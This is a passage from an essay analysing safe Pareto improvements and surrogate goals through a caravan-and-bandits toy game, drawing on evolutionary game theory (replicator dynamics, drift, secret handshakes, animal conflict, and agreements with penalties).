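A larger discount attracts more new threats. If the bandits gain g from each unarmed robbery of a caravan that gives in, the newcomers are those who earn between 3 and 3 + g elsewhere. With a tiny discount there would be hardly any. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, notes that a tiny discount is enough as long as neither side has private information. With private information, the victim may think the threatener does better by threatening the surrogate goal when the threatener doesn't think so.

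Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who alone knows how much they would lose by carrying out each threat, for instance in reputation. The threatener picks whichever threat would lose them less. If this is the threat against the surrogate goal, the victim escapes the real harm but has to bargain with someone who has less to lose. Baumann estimates the result with the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The victim concedes half the difference between the threatener's two possible losses, scaled down if the threat is less than fully credible.

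In Baumann's example, the costs of the real and surrogate threats both vary at random with a standard deviation of 1. If the two threats cost the same on average, half of all threats go to the surrogate goal, and by Baumann's formula the victim loses about 0.28 in bargaining when threats are fully credible. This loss arises because the threatener can choose whichever threat costs less each time. If the surrogate threat costs 2 less on average, 92 percent of threats go to the surrogate goal, but the bargaining loss rises to about 1.03. Baumann concludes that this loss may still be worth accepting if the real threat is terrible enough. But the model assumes that a threatener is already present, so it leaves out the losses from attracting new ones.

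The discount may have to be larger if the threatener is unsure how much the victim cares about the surrogate goal. Baumann's *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (2019) considers a threatener who would do very badly by picking a victim who hardly cares about that goal. Suppose the threatener knows exactly how vulnerable the original goal is, but its estimate for the surrogate goal is lognormal with a log-variance of 1. Baumann's condition then requires the surrogate goal to look, on average, about 2.7 times as vulnerable as the original. Baumann doubts that real situations must involve such strong trade-offs.

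Circumstances can also change the discount after the victim has chosen the surrogate goal. For example, better mining technology might make platinum spheres cheap to produce. Baumann suggests choosing a rule that assigns a different surrogate goal to each environment, so that threats stay equally attractive.

DiGiovanni describes the discount as a ratio, α. The victim responds to a surrogate threat as it would to a real threat that is α times as bad for the threatener to carry out. In the caravan example α is 2, because a refused demand leaves unarmed bandits with −1 and armed bandits with −2. DiGiovanni suggests a ratio above 1 to compensate threateners who aren't sure that the victim will take the surrogate threat seriously. The argument that both sides gain holds everything else fixed, including the number of threateners.

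A bandit's best alternative may also be to rob another merchant. If other caravans give in to armed robbery, robbing them is worth 3 to the bandit and robbing the one merchant who has adopted the SPI is worth 4, so that merchant would attract bandits from the whole forest. The reader who proposed the toy-gun promise expected that an institution known for using SPIs would outcompete others, but only if threateners kept threatening everyone about equally often. If every merchant adopted the SPI, the bandits would have no reason to prefer one merchant over another.

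### Paying the other side

Kovařík suggests side-payments, which could take a range of values. If the caravan resists unarmed bandits and the merchant pays them t, the merchant has 9 − t and the bandits have t − 1. Both get at least their original 3 if t is between 4 and 6. At t = 5, each side gets 4, the same as in a peaceful robbery.

The same payment would keep the rangers in the forest. They would stay for anything above 2, since they can earn 1 by farming, but they need at least 4 to be as well off as they were originally. Bandits who can farm would cost less. Paying them 2 to stay on their farms gives them 3 in total and leaves the merchant with 7.

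The contract must stop the merchant from keeping the money, and the bandits from taking it and then coming armed. A third party could hold the payment until the caravan arrives safely. If the merchant could have the SPI without the payment, it would refuse to pay and get 9, so the bandits must be free to come armed unless the merchant accepts both the SPI and the payment.

The contract must also specify who can collect the money. If anyone who turns up unarmed can collect t, then turning up is worth t − 1. A payment of 6 would attract everybody who earns less than 5 elsewhere. A payment of 4 makes turning up worth 3, the same as an armed robbery of a caravan that gives in, so it attracts only people who would already have robbed such caravans. Paying people to farm is harder to control, because any farmer could claim to be a retired bandit.

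But the bandits have no reason to ask for as little as 4. They could hold out for 6, and if the two sides can't agree on an amount, they return to armed ambushes. The payment must also reach the bandits mostly intact. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume in their work on agreements with payments that players can transfer any amount without loss. If a third of the payment were lost in transit, the merchant would have to spend 6 for the bandits to receive 4, and would be left with the same 3 as before. If more than a third were lost, any payment large enough to compensate the bandits would leave the merchant worse off than before.

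## What happens when strategies are selected and not reasoned out?

In the meta-game, the merchant works out that the bandits will come unarmed and changes the caravan's orders before it leaves. Real merchants might never reason like this. They might keep orders that have served them well, or copy a neighbour whose caravans come home full. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) argue in *Learning To Be Imperfect* that observed behaviour almost always comes from this kind of trial and error rather than careful reasoning. Kovařík also considers a large population in which successful strategies spread. If the bandits have no outside option, the population ends up at the same outcome that reasoning led to, but the SPI works as intended for a period first. If the bandits can leave, that outcome is no longer stable.

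### Many merchants and many bandits

Suppose there are many merchants and many bands of bandits, each with a fixed strategy. A merchant tells its caravans either to give in or to resist, and a band either uses the SPI or comes armed. As before, every merchant is willing to sign. In each round, every merchant meets a random band. Each strategy's share of its own population then grows or shrinks in proportion to exp(u), where u is its average payoff against the other population.

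If a strategy earns 1 more than its only rival, the ratio of its share to the rival's grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, each round. The natural logarithm of this ratio (the log-odds) changes each round by the difference in payoffs, which makes the process easy to follow by hand.

Strategies can spread in this way without any merchant going bankrupt. In the continuous version, the replicator dynamics, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) recounts that researchers first derived this equation from natural selection, and later from people imitating each other and from exponential weights, a learning algorithm that uses the same rule as Kovařík's model.

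These processes can behave differently when the population changes in large steps. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares them in a class of congestion games, where an option gets worse as more players choose it. The replicator dynamics always settled down, but exponential weights almost inevitably became chaotic as the steps grew. Such chaos can't occur in the caravan game without an outside option, because using the SPI earns the bandits more whatever the merchants do.

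### A success that lasts about six rounds

Let y be the share of bands that use the SPI and so are unarmed. Giving in earns a merchant 3 from armed bandits and 4 from unarmed ones, or 3 + y on average. Resisting earns −2 from armed bandits and 9 from unarmed ones, or −2 + 11y on average. The log-odds of resisting therefore change by 10y − 5 each round. The SPI is always worth 1 to the bandits, so the log-odds of using it rise by 1 each round.

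Kovařík describes the path only in words. The figures below are a new calculation from the meta-game's payoffs. The calculation starts with 1 percent of bands using the SPI and 1 percent of merchants resisting.

| Rounds completed | Bands using the SPI | Merchants resisting | Bandits' average payoff | Merchants' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 5 | 60% | almost none | 3.60 | 3.60 |
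| 8 | 97% | almost none | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 3.98 | 4.02 |
| 11 | 99.8% | 36% | 2.20 | 5.79 |
| 12 | 99.9% | 99% | −0.94 | 8.93 |
| 13 | nearly all | nearly all | −1.00 | 9.00 |

Resisting is a bad strategy while most bandits are armed, so it almost disappears at first. After five rounds, only about one caravan in 13 billion resists. By then most bandits use the SPI and resisting has become the better strategy, but it takes several more rounds to recover from so few. In the meantime, nearly all bandits come unarmed, nearly all caravans still give in as they did before the SPI, and both sides earn almost 4.

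In rounds 6 to 10, the high payoff of the rare merchant that resists is a sign of trouble, even though the agreement looks successful and average payoffs show no problem. After eight rounds, this merchant earns about 8.6 and its neighbours about 4. Once almost all bandits are unarmed, this advantage multiplies the odds of resisting by about 148 each round, so resistance rises from 0.4 percent to 99 percent in two rounds.

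The end point doesn't depend on the starting shares, as long as each strategy has at least a few users. The bands come to use the SPI, and then the merchants come to resist them. This is also the equilibrium of the one-shot game, so a merchant who could reason it out would have resisted from the start.

The timing depends on the initial shares. If only one band in a thousand used the SPI at first, its use would pass half after about 7 rounds instead of 5, and resistance would pass half between rounds 15 and 16 instead of between 11 and 12. An SPI that starts out rarer therefore stays successful for longer, because resistance has more time to decline before it becomes advantageous. The timing also depends on how strongly payoffs affect the shares. If that effect were a tenth as strong, SPI use would pass half after about 46 rounds and resistance after about 102.

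Real populations are too small for only one merchant in 13 billion to resist. In a population of 1,000, the last resister would probably disappear in the first round. The SPI would then keep working until some merchant tried resistance again, perhaps by mistake. If all the bandits were unarmed by then, this merchant's strategy would spread to about 13 percent of merchants after one round and 96 percent after two. The agreement could last for years, but only because no merchant had tried resisting.

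### A change that nobody intends

Kovařík warned that selection could make bargaining policies tougher without anyone intending it, and that happens in this model. It happens even if no merchant notices that the bandits now come unarmed.

This makes the as-if requirement harder to meet than it first appeared. Suppose every merchant follows it, never changing its caravans' orders because of the SPI, and can prove this to the bandits. If the merchants that happened to give orders to resist expand while the others shrink, the typical caravan still becomes tougher, and the bandits end up with −1 even though every merchant kept its promise.

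In the one-shot game, the bandit leader could predict this and might look for protection before signing, but a band that only copies successful bands can't plan ahead. After resistance takes over, using the SPI is still the better choice, so bands don't go back to their weapons even though they did better when everyone carried them.

### When a state is stable

A population state is evolutionarily stable if small groups of players with other strategies can't invade it. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (Tuyls, Pérolat and colleagues, 2018) explains that newcomers must do worse than the players already there, so that their strategy eventually disappears. If the newcomers do equally well, selection doesn't remove them.

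Merchants and bandits have different roles, so their strategies evolve in separate populations. The economist Reinhard Selten showed in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1978) that only a strict Nash equilibrium is evolutionarily stable in games like this. An equilibrium is strict if any player who changes strategy alone does worse, whereas in an ordinary Nash equilibrium that player might do just as well.

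Geritz (2011) gives a short proof in lecture notes. The merchants illustrate the idea. They never meet each other on the road, so the payoff of a new kind of merchant depends only on the bandits, not on how many other merchants have copied it. If the newcomer ties with the existing merchants when it is rare, it will still tie when it is common, as long as the bandits haven't changed, so nothing ever drives it out. This also means that an evolutionarily stable state can't contain a mixture of strategies in either population, because the strategies in a mixed equilibrium must tie.

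The end of the path in the table passes this test. When all bandits use the SPI and all merchants resist, a merchant who gives in gets 4 instead of 9, and a band that comes armed gets −2 instead of −1. The earlier arrangement, in which bandits come armed and merchants give in, fails the test. It can persist if no band has ever used the SPI, because there is nobody to copy, but a single band that starts using the SPI can undo it.

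Kovařík's broader claim about the population is that, when the bandits can farm, the equilibrium in which they farm and the merchants resist is the only evolutionarily stable state, and that under this process such states coincide with Nash equilibria. Every evolutionarily stable state is a Nash equilibrium, but the reverse doesn't hold. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, gives the standard results that under the replicator dynamics strict equilibria are attractors, to which nearby populations return, while Nash equilibria in general are only rest points.

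### When the bandits can leave

Now suppose the bands can farm for a payoff of 1. A merchant that resists instead of giving in gains 5 against unarmed bandits, loses 5 against armed ones, and gains nothing when the band is farming.

Suppose 1 percent of bands farm at the start, 1 percent use the SPI and the rest rob caravans armed. The first twelve rounds look much as they did before, and farming nearly vanishes because robbery pays so well. Once the merchants resist, farmers earn 2 more than robbers each round, but there are so few farmers to copy that it takes until about round 29 for half the bands to farm. Bands keep losing money on robbery for some 17 rounds, when a bandit leader who understood the game would have quit immediately. If a few bands kept trying farming, so that 1 percent were farming when resistance took over, most bands would give up robbery within about three rounds.

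Nearly all merchants resist by the time the bandits have gone, which matches Kovařík's prediction. The bandits would lose by returning, but the state isn't evolutionarily stable, because a new merchant whose caravans have orders to give in does exactly as well as everybody else.

The same tie occurs in every equilibrium where at least 3/5 of merchants resist, so none of these equilibria is strict. No other outcome of the game with farming is a strict equilibrium either, so the game has no evolutionarily stable state.

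The range of equilibria with at least 3/5 of merchants resisting doesn't qualify as a strict set, so strictness can't establish that the range is stable as a group. *Strictness and Evolutionary Stability* (Balkenborg, 1994) extends the idea of a strict equilibrium to sets of equilibria. Such a set must contain every state the population can reach when one side switches to a strategy that does equally well. This range doesn't, because merchants can switch to giving in without losing anything, and if enough of them do, the bandits want to come back.

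### How resistance wears away

A brief disturbance does little harm. If 90 percent of merchants resist and a few unarmed bands return, those bands lose money, and the merchants who resist them do better than the others. The bands go back to farming, and resistance rises slightly. But most merchants' orders go untested most of the time, so small changes in them can add up.

Suppose 1 percent of merchants retire each round, and half of their successors start out with orders to resist. If no bandits appear, resistance falls from 100 percent to 60 percent in about 160 rounds, although nobody has decided that caravans should give in and no merchant has lost money from the change. After that, unarmed robbery pays better than farming.

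Evolutionary game theorists call this kind of change drift. *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1999) shows that when equilibria differ only in what players would do in situations that never arise, they often form connected groups, like the range here. Whether a population stays near such a group can depend on small disturbances that most models leave out.

Gale and colleagues studied the same problem in the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who thinks only about money should accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this will offer as little as possible. But a responder who would refuse low offers loses nothing if nobody makes them, just as a merchant loses nothing from orders to give in if no bandits come.

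In their simulations, the sum was 40 and the smallest offer was 1. Every strategy was equally common at the start, and a fixed share of each population kept choosing at random because they had mistaken the game for another one. When this noise was equal in both populations, most proposers ended up offering 7. The usual offer was 9 when responders were ten times as noisy as proposers. It fell to 2 or 3 when proposers were ten times as noisy, and to 1 when they were a hundred times as noisy. Noisy proposers keep making low offers, so responders who refuse low offers keep losing money, whereas noisy responders keep reintroducing refusals. Gale and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on which population is noisier, even when both have very little noise.

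The caravan game has the same tension, although here the testing preserves resistance instead of eliminating it. Suppose 1 percent of merchants retire each round as before, and a small share of bands try an unarmed robbery each round whether or not it pays. The next table shows the level where resistance settles when armed robbers are left out of the calculation.

| Bands that try an unarmed robbery each round | Merchants resisting in the long run |
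|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 72% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 62% |

So a road where someone occasionally attempts robbery can stay safer than one where nobody does. This also illustrates another result by Binmore and Samuelson, that drift can create a stable state near a group of equilibria that are not stable on their own. With one attempt per 10,000 bands, resistance settles just above the level at which the bandits would return in large numbers, and about one band in a thousand is robbing at any time.

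If nobody tests the merchants for a long time, robbery returns in outbreaks. Suppose resistance has drifted down to 50 percent when one band in 10,000 resumes robbery under the SPI. It earns 1.5 on average, and others copy it. After about 14 rounds, nearly 3 percent of bands are robbing caravans. By then enough merchants resist to make robbery unprofitable, and the outbreak dies down with about 74 percent of merchants resisting. If novices keep arriving as before, resistance falls below 60 percent again about 85 rounds later. Step size matters here too. In the continuous version, the same outbreak peaks at about 2 percent of bands and leaves resistance near 69 percent, because merchants respond as it grows and not only at the end of each round.

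A population that starts with most bands farming and half the merchants resisting goes through only these small outbreaks, so the SPI never becomes common. A population that starts with most bands robbing and 1 percent of merchants resisting goes through several periods of nearly universal SPI use. The starting point therefore affects whether the SPI ever becomes common, and not only the timing, as it did in the game without farming.

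### Small populations

Chance matters more when there are only a hundred merchants. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (Veller and Hayward, 2015) shows how to calculate what happens when new strategies appear very rarely. Each new strategy then either dies out or takes over its population before the next one appears. As a result, nearly all the time, all merchants share one strategy and all bands share another. How often each such pairing occurs depends on how likely each new strategy is to take over.

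We can apply this method to the caravan game by hand. Suppose there are 100 merchants and 100 bands, and after each change one member reproduces with a probability proportional to exp(payoff) and replaces another at random. When all merchants resist and all bands farm, a merchant that gives in has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over, because giving in doesn't change its payoff. If it does take over, no merchant resists, and a band that then tries unarmed robbery has a 95 percent chance of taking over among the bands. A band that tries armed robbery instead has an 86 percent chance.

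The population therefore moves in a cycle. Merchants drift into giving in, bandits return, and any that came armed switch to the SPI. Merchants then learn to resist, and the bandits leave again. Over the long run, the population spends about 96 percent of the time in the safe state, where all merchants resist and all bands farm. The SPI works as intended about 1 percent of the time. With 1,000 merchants and 1,000 bands, the population would be in the safe state more than 99 percent of the time, because a strategy that makes no difference is less likely to take over a larger population.

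Kovařík's prediction thus usually matches what a visitor would see, even though the state is not evolutionarily stable. But this depends on new strategies being rare and on chance alone deciding whether giving in spreads. If new merchants keep arriving with orders to give in, resistance falls in large populations too. The outcome can also depend on how merchants imitate each other. In the simplest cyclic conflict between two populations, *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts* (2007) finds that the average drift under one updating rule changes direction at a critical population size.

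### Why a closed road may stay closed

Kovařík's story of the rangers ends with the merchants staying at home and the rangers farming, which is a strict equilibrium. If only one merchant sends a caravan, that merchant gets −1 instead of 0, and if only one ranger returns, that ranger gets −1 instead of 1. This outcome is therefore evolutionarily stable, unlike the safe road in the bandit story.

Abolishing the SPI would not reopen the road. The old arrangement would be stable again if it were restored, but a small group of players could not restore it. Merchants would gain from sending caravans that give in only if more than a quarter of the rangers had returned with their weapons, and rangers would gain from returning only if more than half the merchants were sending such caravans. Before the SPI, the same thresholds kept the road working even if a few players deviated, but now they keep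 it closed.

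## Do other models of selection favour commitments like these?

None of the established models of evolution contains an SPI, but several include something that an SPI depends on: players who recognise each other, goals that others can see, weapons kept in reserve, and penalties for breaking an agreement. These models give some reason to expect that conditional agreements will spread. Among the merchants, tougher bargaining took over afterwards, but the models also include conditions that could prevent this.

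### The secret handshake

A population can be stuck with a bad arrangement because nobody gains by being the only one to change. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, described a kind of mutant that can escape. Suppose players meet in random pairs and each chooses A or B. Both get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If everybody chooses B, a newcomer who chooses A gets 0. But suppose some newcomers give a signal, which Robson called a secret handshake, and choose A with anyone who returns it and B with everyone else. They get 1 when they meet an old player, as old players do with each other, and 2 when they meet another newcomer who gives the signal, so they spread until everybody chooses A.

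In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain is temporary. With the payoffs used earlier, players who always defect get 2 each, and players who cooperate only with those who give the signal get 3 from each other. But an imitator who gives the signal and then defects gets 4 from them. Imitators therefore spread, and everybody soon gets 2 again.

Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, note that another group can then start again with a different signal. They calculated that cooperation occurs half the time on average as mutations become extremely rare, although in the 2001 journal version they claim only that it occurs some positive fraction of the time. In their simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last for long periods, especially if its payoff was much higher than that of mutual defection. *Observations on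 Cooperation* (2020) describes a version in which sending the signal lowers a player's payoff. Players who defect without sending the signal can then replace the imitators, returning the population to its starting state.

The pattern also depends on the game. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) simulated 1,800 players with 100 possible signals, using the same exponential selection rule as the caravan model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Snowdrift, a relative of Chicken, cooperation survived but defection stayed more common. A signal spread while it attracted cooperation, then lost its value as others learned to exploit the players who responded to it. In the Stag Hunt, where nobody gains by betraying a cooperator, nearly everyone ended up cooperating.

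Aliceland's instruction in the desert example resembles a handshake, because it changes the country's behaviour only towards countries with an identical program. Suppose many countries play the desert game in random pairs, and each demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium. By a new calculation from the payoffs given earlier, each country's average payoff from an encounter is 0.75 without the agreement and 1 if both have signed. Countries that sign therefore do as well as non-signers when they meet a non-signer and better when they meet another signer, so signing spreads.

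An imitator can't display Aliceland's program and then send an army, because a copy of the program behaves like the original. But two countries with identical programs can leave the bargaining to commissions that bargain differently. A country whose commission always demands the desert from fellow signers gets 1.75 from them instead of 1, so this policy spreads too.

Once every signer bargains this way, each country gets 1, which is still more than the original 0.75. Tough bargaining in the desert doesn't reduce the total, because two unarmed countries always divide 2, whereas the imitators in the Prisoner's Dilemma eliminate the whole gain from cooperation. Selection in the desert favours signing, but it also undermines the old bargaining policy.

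### Goals that others can see

Economists have also modelled how preferences evolve, starting with Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari in 1992. Players in these models act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. A preference that looks self-defeating can then survive because of its effect on other players.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, give two examples. In an Ultimatum Game over 4 euros, a responder who accepts any positive amount will get at most 1. If the proposer knows that the responder would rather have nothing than accept less than 2, the proposer does best to offer 2. In a trust game, one player can keep 3 euros or send them to a second player, who receives double and decides how much to return. A selfish second player would return nothing, so the first player keeps the money. If the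 first player knows that the second will return 4 of the 6 euros, the first player sends the money and both gain, ending with 4 and 2 instead of 3 and 0.

The commitment in the trust game makes both players better off, but the one in the Ultimatum Game only gets the responder a larger share. Akdeniz and van Veelen add that commitments can also evolve when they reduce the total payoff. They doubt that the kind of drift Gale and colleagues studied can explain why people refuse low offers, because people in experiments know that refusing costs them money.

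Both examples require the other player to know about the commitment in time. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) reviews models by Ok and Vega-Redondo, by Ely and Yilankaya, and by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, in which the outcome depends heavily on how well players can observe each other's preferences. If they observe them perfectly, or often enough, only efficient outcomes (those with the highest total payoff) are stable. If nobody can observe a preference, it affects only what its owner does, and departures from self-interest tend to die out, though they can survive if players with similar preferences meet more often than by chance.

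Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve too. Greater sophistication is costly, but it sometimes lets players hide their preferences and intentions from less sophisticated opponents. Under mild conditions, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. That effective cost is the smallest ratio, across the higher levels of sophistication, of a level's cost to its probability of deceiving the least sophisticated players.

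In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player gains 1 by betraying a cooperator. Suppose there is only one higher level, and being at it lowers a player's payoff by 0.3. If players at that level deceive successfully half the time, the ratio is 0.6 and cooperation is unstable, but if they succeed only a fifth of the time, the ratio is 1.5 and cooperation is stable.

These results are encouraging for surrogate goals that others can see. Alice's concern about the platinum sphere benefits her because Bob knows about it and aims his threat at the sphere. If such goals were invisible, threateners would not respond to them and selection would not favour them.

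A hidden bargaining policy is harder to sustain. A merchant who secretly tells the caravan to resist unarmed bandits gets 9 instead of 4, and the bandits can't respond to orders they can't see. By analogy with Heller and Mohlin's condition, this would be unprofitable only if hiding the orders lowered the merchant's payoff by more than 5 per successful deception.

Making the policy visible might not preserve it either. Suppose bands can read each merchant's orders and choose their best response. A merchant who always gives in meets unarmed bandits and gets 4, while one who gives in only to armed bandits meets armed ones and gets 3. Visibility therefore favours the SPI over the second policy. But a merchant who visibly resists everybody gets 9, because the bands leave that caravan alone. Like the responder in the Ultimatum Game, this merchant benefits from a reputation for refusing.

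The efficiency results also favour leaving caravans alone. The two sides get a total payoff of 9 if the bandits forage, but only 8 if they rob a caravan peacefully.

### Why animals hold back

Some snakes wrestle without using their fangs, and male mule deer push against each other's antlers but don't strike an opponent that exposes its unprotected side. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) showed how such restraint could benefit the individual, whereas biologists had earlier explained it as good for the species. Their model resembles the unarmed ambush more closely than the others do, because in it two contestants settle a real conflict with less dangerous methods.

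Two animals take turns, and each can use a conventional tactic, use a dangerous tactic, or retreat. Maynard Smith and Price compared five strategies:

- Mouse fights conventionally and flees at the first dangerous attack.
- Hawk always fights dangerously until it wins or suffers a serious injury.
- Bully attacks dangerously but backs down if its opponent keeps fighting back.
- Retaliator fights conventionally unless attacked, and then fights back dangerously.
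- Prober-Retaliator behaves like Retaliator but occasionally tries a dangerous attack. It continues if the opponent doesn't fight back and otherwise returns to conventional tactics.

They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing. Winning added 60 to an animal's payoff, a serious injury subtracted 100, and a scratch subtracted 2. Each dangerous attack had a 10 percent chance of causing serious injury. An uninjured animal also gained up to 20 for a short contest. Each cell shows the row strategy's average payoff against the column strategy, rounded to a whole number.

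| | Mouse | Hawk | Bully | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29 | 20 | 20 | 29 | 17 |
| Hawk | 80 | −20 | 75 | −18 | −19 |
| Bully | 80 | 5 | 42 | 12 | 11 |
| Retaliator | 29 | −22 | 57 | 29 | 23 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 57 | −20 | 59 | 27 | 22 |

Contests are harmless in a population of Mice or of Retaliators. A Hawk earns 80 among Mice, where a Mouse earns 29, but loses 18 on average among Retaliators. Restraint lasts only if the animals are ready to abandon it when attacked. Maynard Smith and Price therefore don't expect purely symbolic fighting to evolve unless something else penalises animals that ignore the symbols.

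The result also depends on the stakes. Hawk would be stable if each dangerous attack had a 90 percent chance of causing serious injury, since striking first would then usually decide the contest. It would also do best if retreating uninjured were as bad as serious injury, as it might be for an animal with only one chance to mate.

Maynard Smith and Price call Retaliator evolutionarily stable because no other strategy does better against it. But Mouse does as well as Retaliator against both Retaliators and Mice, so Retaliator doesn't meet the stricter definition they give later in the paper. The tie lets Mice accumulate by chance, as with the merchants' orders when no bandits come.

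According to Maynard Smith and Price, Prober-Retaliator does better than Retaliator once more than 7 percent of the population are Mice. The payoffs in the table also imply that Bullies could invade a mixture of Retaliators and Mice at about 25 percent Mice, and Hawks could at about 48 percent. Some probing helps prevent these invasions, because Mice do worse than Retaliators against animals that probe.

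The bandits' SPI removes the threat of retaliation, since bandits who leave their weapons at home can't fight if the caravan refuses. Suppose instead that they demand payment quietly and keep their weapons hidden unless the caravan refuses. Each side gets 4 if the caravan gives in, and −2 if it refuses and they fight. Merchants who expect this would give in.

But a band with no weapons also gets 4 from a caravan that gives in, and loses only 1 if the caravan refuses. Selection therefore doesn't preserve the hidden weapons, and if any merchants resist, bands that carry weapons do worse than bands that don't. By a new calculation from Kovařík's payoffs, resisting becomes profitable once fewer than 5 in 11 bands would fight. Retaliation would do better if merchants resisted only to test the bands and paid as soon as weapons appeared. A band that drew its weapons would then get 3, as in an ordinary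 armed robbery, and an unarmed band would get −1.

Bandits might also pretend to be armed. Maynard Smith and Price describe a similar problem with animals that display wild rage. Opponents do well to avoid an animal that really is reckless, so other animals benefit from faking recklessness, and opponents then benefit from challenging the fakers. Maynard Smith and Price suggest that musth, a periodic frenzy in male elephants, may escape this cycle because it makes a dark fluid run down the face, which calm elephants can't fake.

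### Agreements with a penalty

Contracts usually protect an agreement with a penalty. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) studied a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Before playing, a proposer can offer an agreement to cooperate, at a cost ε for arranging it. If the other player accepts and then defects, it must pay the proposer compensation δ. If it declines, they don't play and both get 0.

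Three kinds of player threaten the proposers. Plain defectors decline, fakers accept and then defect, and free-riders cooperate if someone offers them an agreement but never pay to arrange one. Han and colleagues worked out when proposers risk-dominate each kind, meaning that proposers earn more than that rival in a population split evenly between the two.

A proposer gets b − c − ε/2 on average from another proposer, because each pays for the agreement half the time, and b − c − ε from a free-rider. A free-rider gets b − c from a proposer and nothing from another free-rider. Proposers therefore do better if

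2(b − c) − 3ε/2 > b − c, or ε < 2(b − c)/3.

The same comparison with fakers gives δ > c + 3ε/4. If b is 4, c is 1 and the agreement costs 1 to arrange, that cost is below its limit of 2, and the compensation must exceed 1.75. When these conditions hold, proposers dominate the population most of the time, and raising the compensation further makes little difference. If courts enforce the compensation only half the time, it must be twice as high.

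Free-riders are the harder problem because they keep the agreement and so never incur the penalty for breach. Proposers can insist on sharing the arrangement cost and refuse to play with anyone who won't. The limit on the cost then rises to 2(b − c), which is 6 in this example. But *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* (2017) reports that if proposers can't tell beforehand who will accept, they need free-riders as allies to isolate defectors.

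The later paper *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) considers what happens when players break an agreement by mistake. It found that players took revenge by defecting in later rounds, but that an apology costly enough to show the offender was sincere could save the agreement, even when mistakes were frequent.

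An agreement that people can decline may also do less damage than a general rule. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between AI developers who can follow safety precautions or work faster without them. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, teams tend to skip them against the common interest when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. At lower risks, everyone is better off if teams move fast, so penalising all unsafe work does harm. Penalising only teams that broke a promise to be safe avoids this harm, and in the model it also improved safety in the range where precautions were needed.

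An SPI likewise leaves those who don't sign as well off as before. But the cost of arranging it must be small. In the caravan example, each side gains 1 if the robbery is peaceful instead of armed, so neither would accept a cost of more than 1 to arrange the agreement.

### What would count as a breach?

A penalty could make the peaceful robbery stable. A merchant who refuses unarmed bandits gets 9 instead of 4, so a fine of more than 5 for refusing would make it better to give in. If every band then came unarmed and every merchant gave in, any merchant who refused would do worse, and so would any band that brought weapons. This outcome is a strict equilibrium and therefore evolutionarily stable.

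But refusing doesn't by itself break the SPI, because some caravans would have resisted armed bandits too, and the agreement is supposed to let them go on resisting. To decide whether a caravan had broken the agreement, a court would have to know whether that caravan would have resisted if the bandits had been armed. In Han and colleagues' 2013 model, by contrast, a player who promised to cooperate and then defects has clearly broken the agreement.

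Fining every refusal avoids that question. In an armed ambush, resisting leaves a caravan 5 worse off than giving in. A fine of 10 keeps this difference when the bandits are unarmed, because a caravan then gets −1 if it refuses and 4 if it gives in. If the fine goes to neither side, each side gains exactly 1 from the SPI whatever the caravan does, so the merchant no longer has a reason to change the orders. But when a caravan refuses, the merchant loses to the fine 10 of the 11 that the SPI would otherwise have saved.

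The handshake, the animal contests and the prior agreements also have limited implications for the bandits, because they all involve a single population in which everyone faces the same opportunities. Heller and Mohlin handle unequal roles by assigning them at random before each encounter. If people took turns as merchants and bandits, even the end of the caravan story would be an improvement, since payoffs of 9 and −1 average 4 and the old robbery gave both roles 3. But people who are always bandits get −1 instead of the 3 they got before.

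## How do repetition and what players know of each other matter?

In most of the caravan models so far, a merchant who turns on unarmed bandits never has to face them again. The meta-game is played once, and in the population models each caravan meets a random band that knows nothing of the merchant's past. But merchants may use the same road for years, and bandits may watch them or hear about them from other bandits. Repeated meetings and knowledge of the merchant's past can make the peaceful robbery work where it would otherwise fail, but they can also give the bandits a reason never to sign.

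### Meeting the same bandits again

Suppose one merchant and one band play the meta-game over and over, with no known end. Kovařík notes that if both care only about their long-run average payoff, many outcomes can be equilibria. Game theorists call this the folk theorem. Roughly, patient players can sustain any average payoffs that their actions can produce, as long as each player gets more than the other could hold it to. The bandits can hold the merchant to 3 by always coming armed, and the merchant can hold the bandits to −1 by always resisting.

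In one of these equilibria, the robbery is peaceful and each side gets 4. The bandits sustain it by threatening to come armed from then on if the caravan ever resists, and they never have to carry out the threat as long as it deters resistance.

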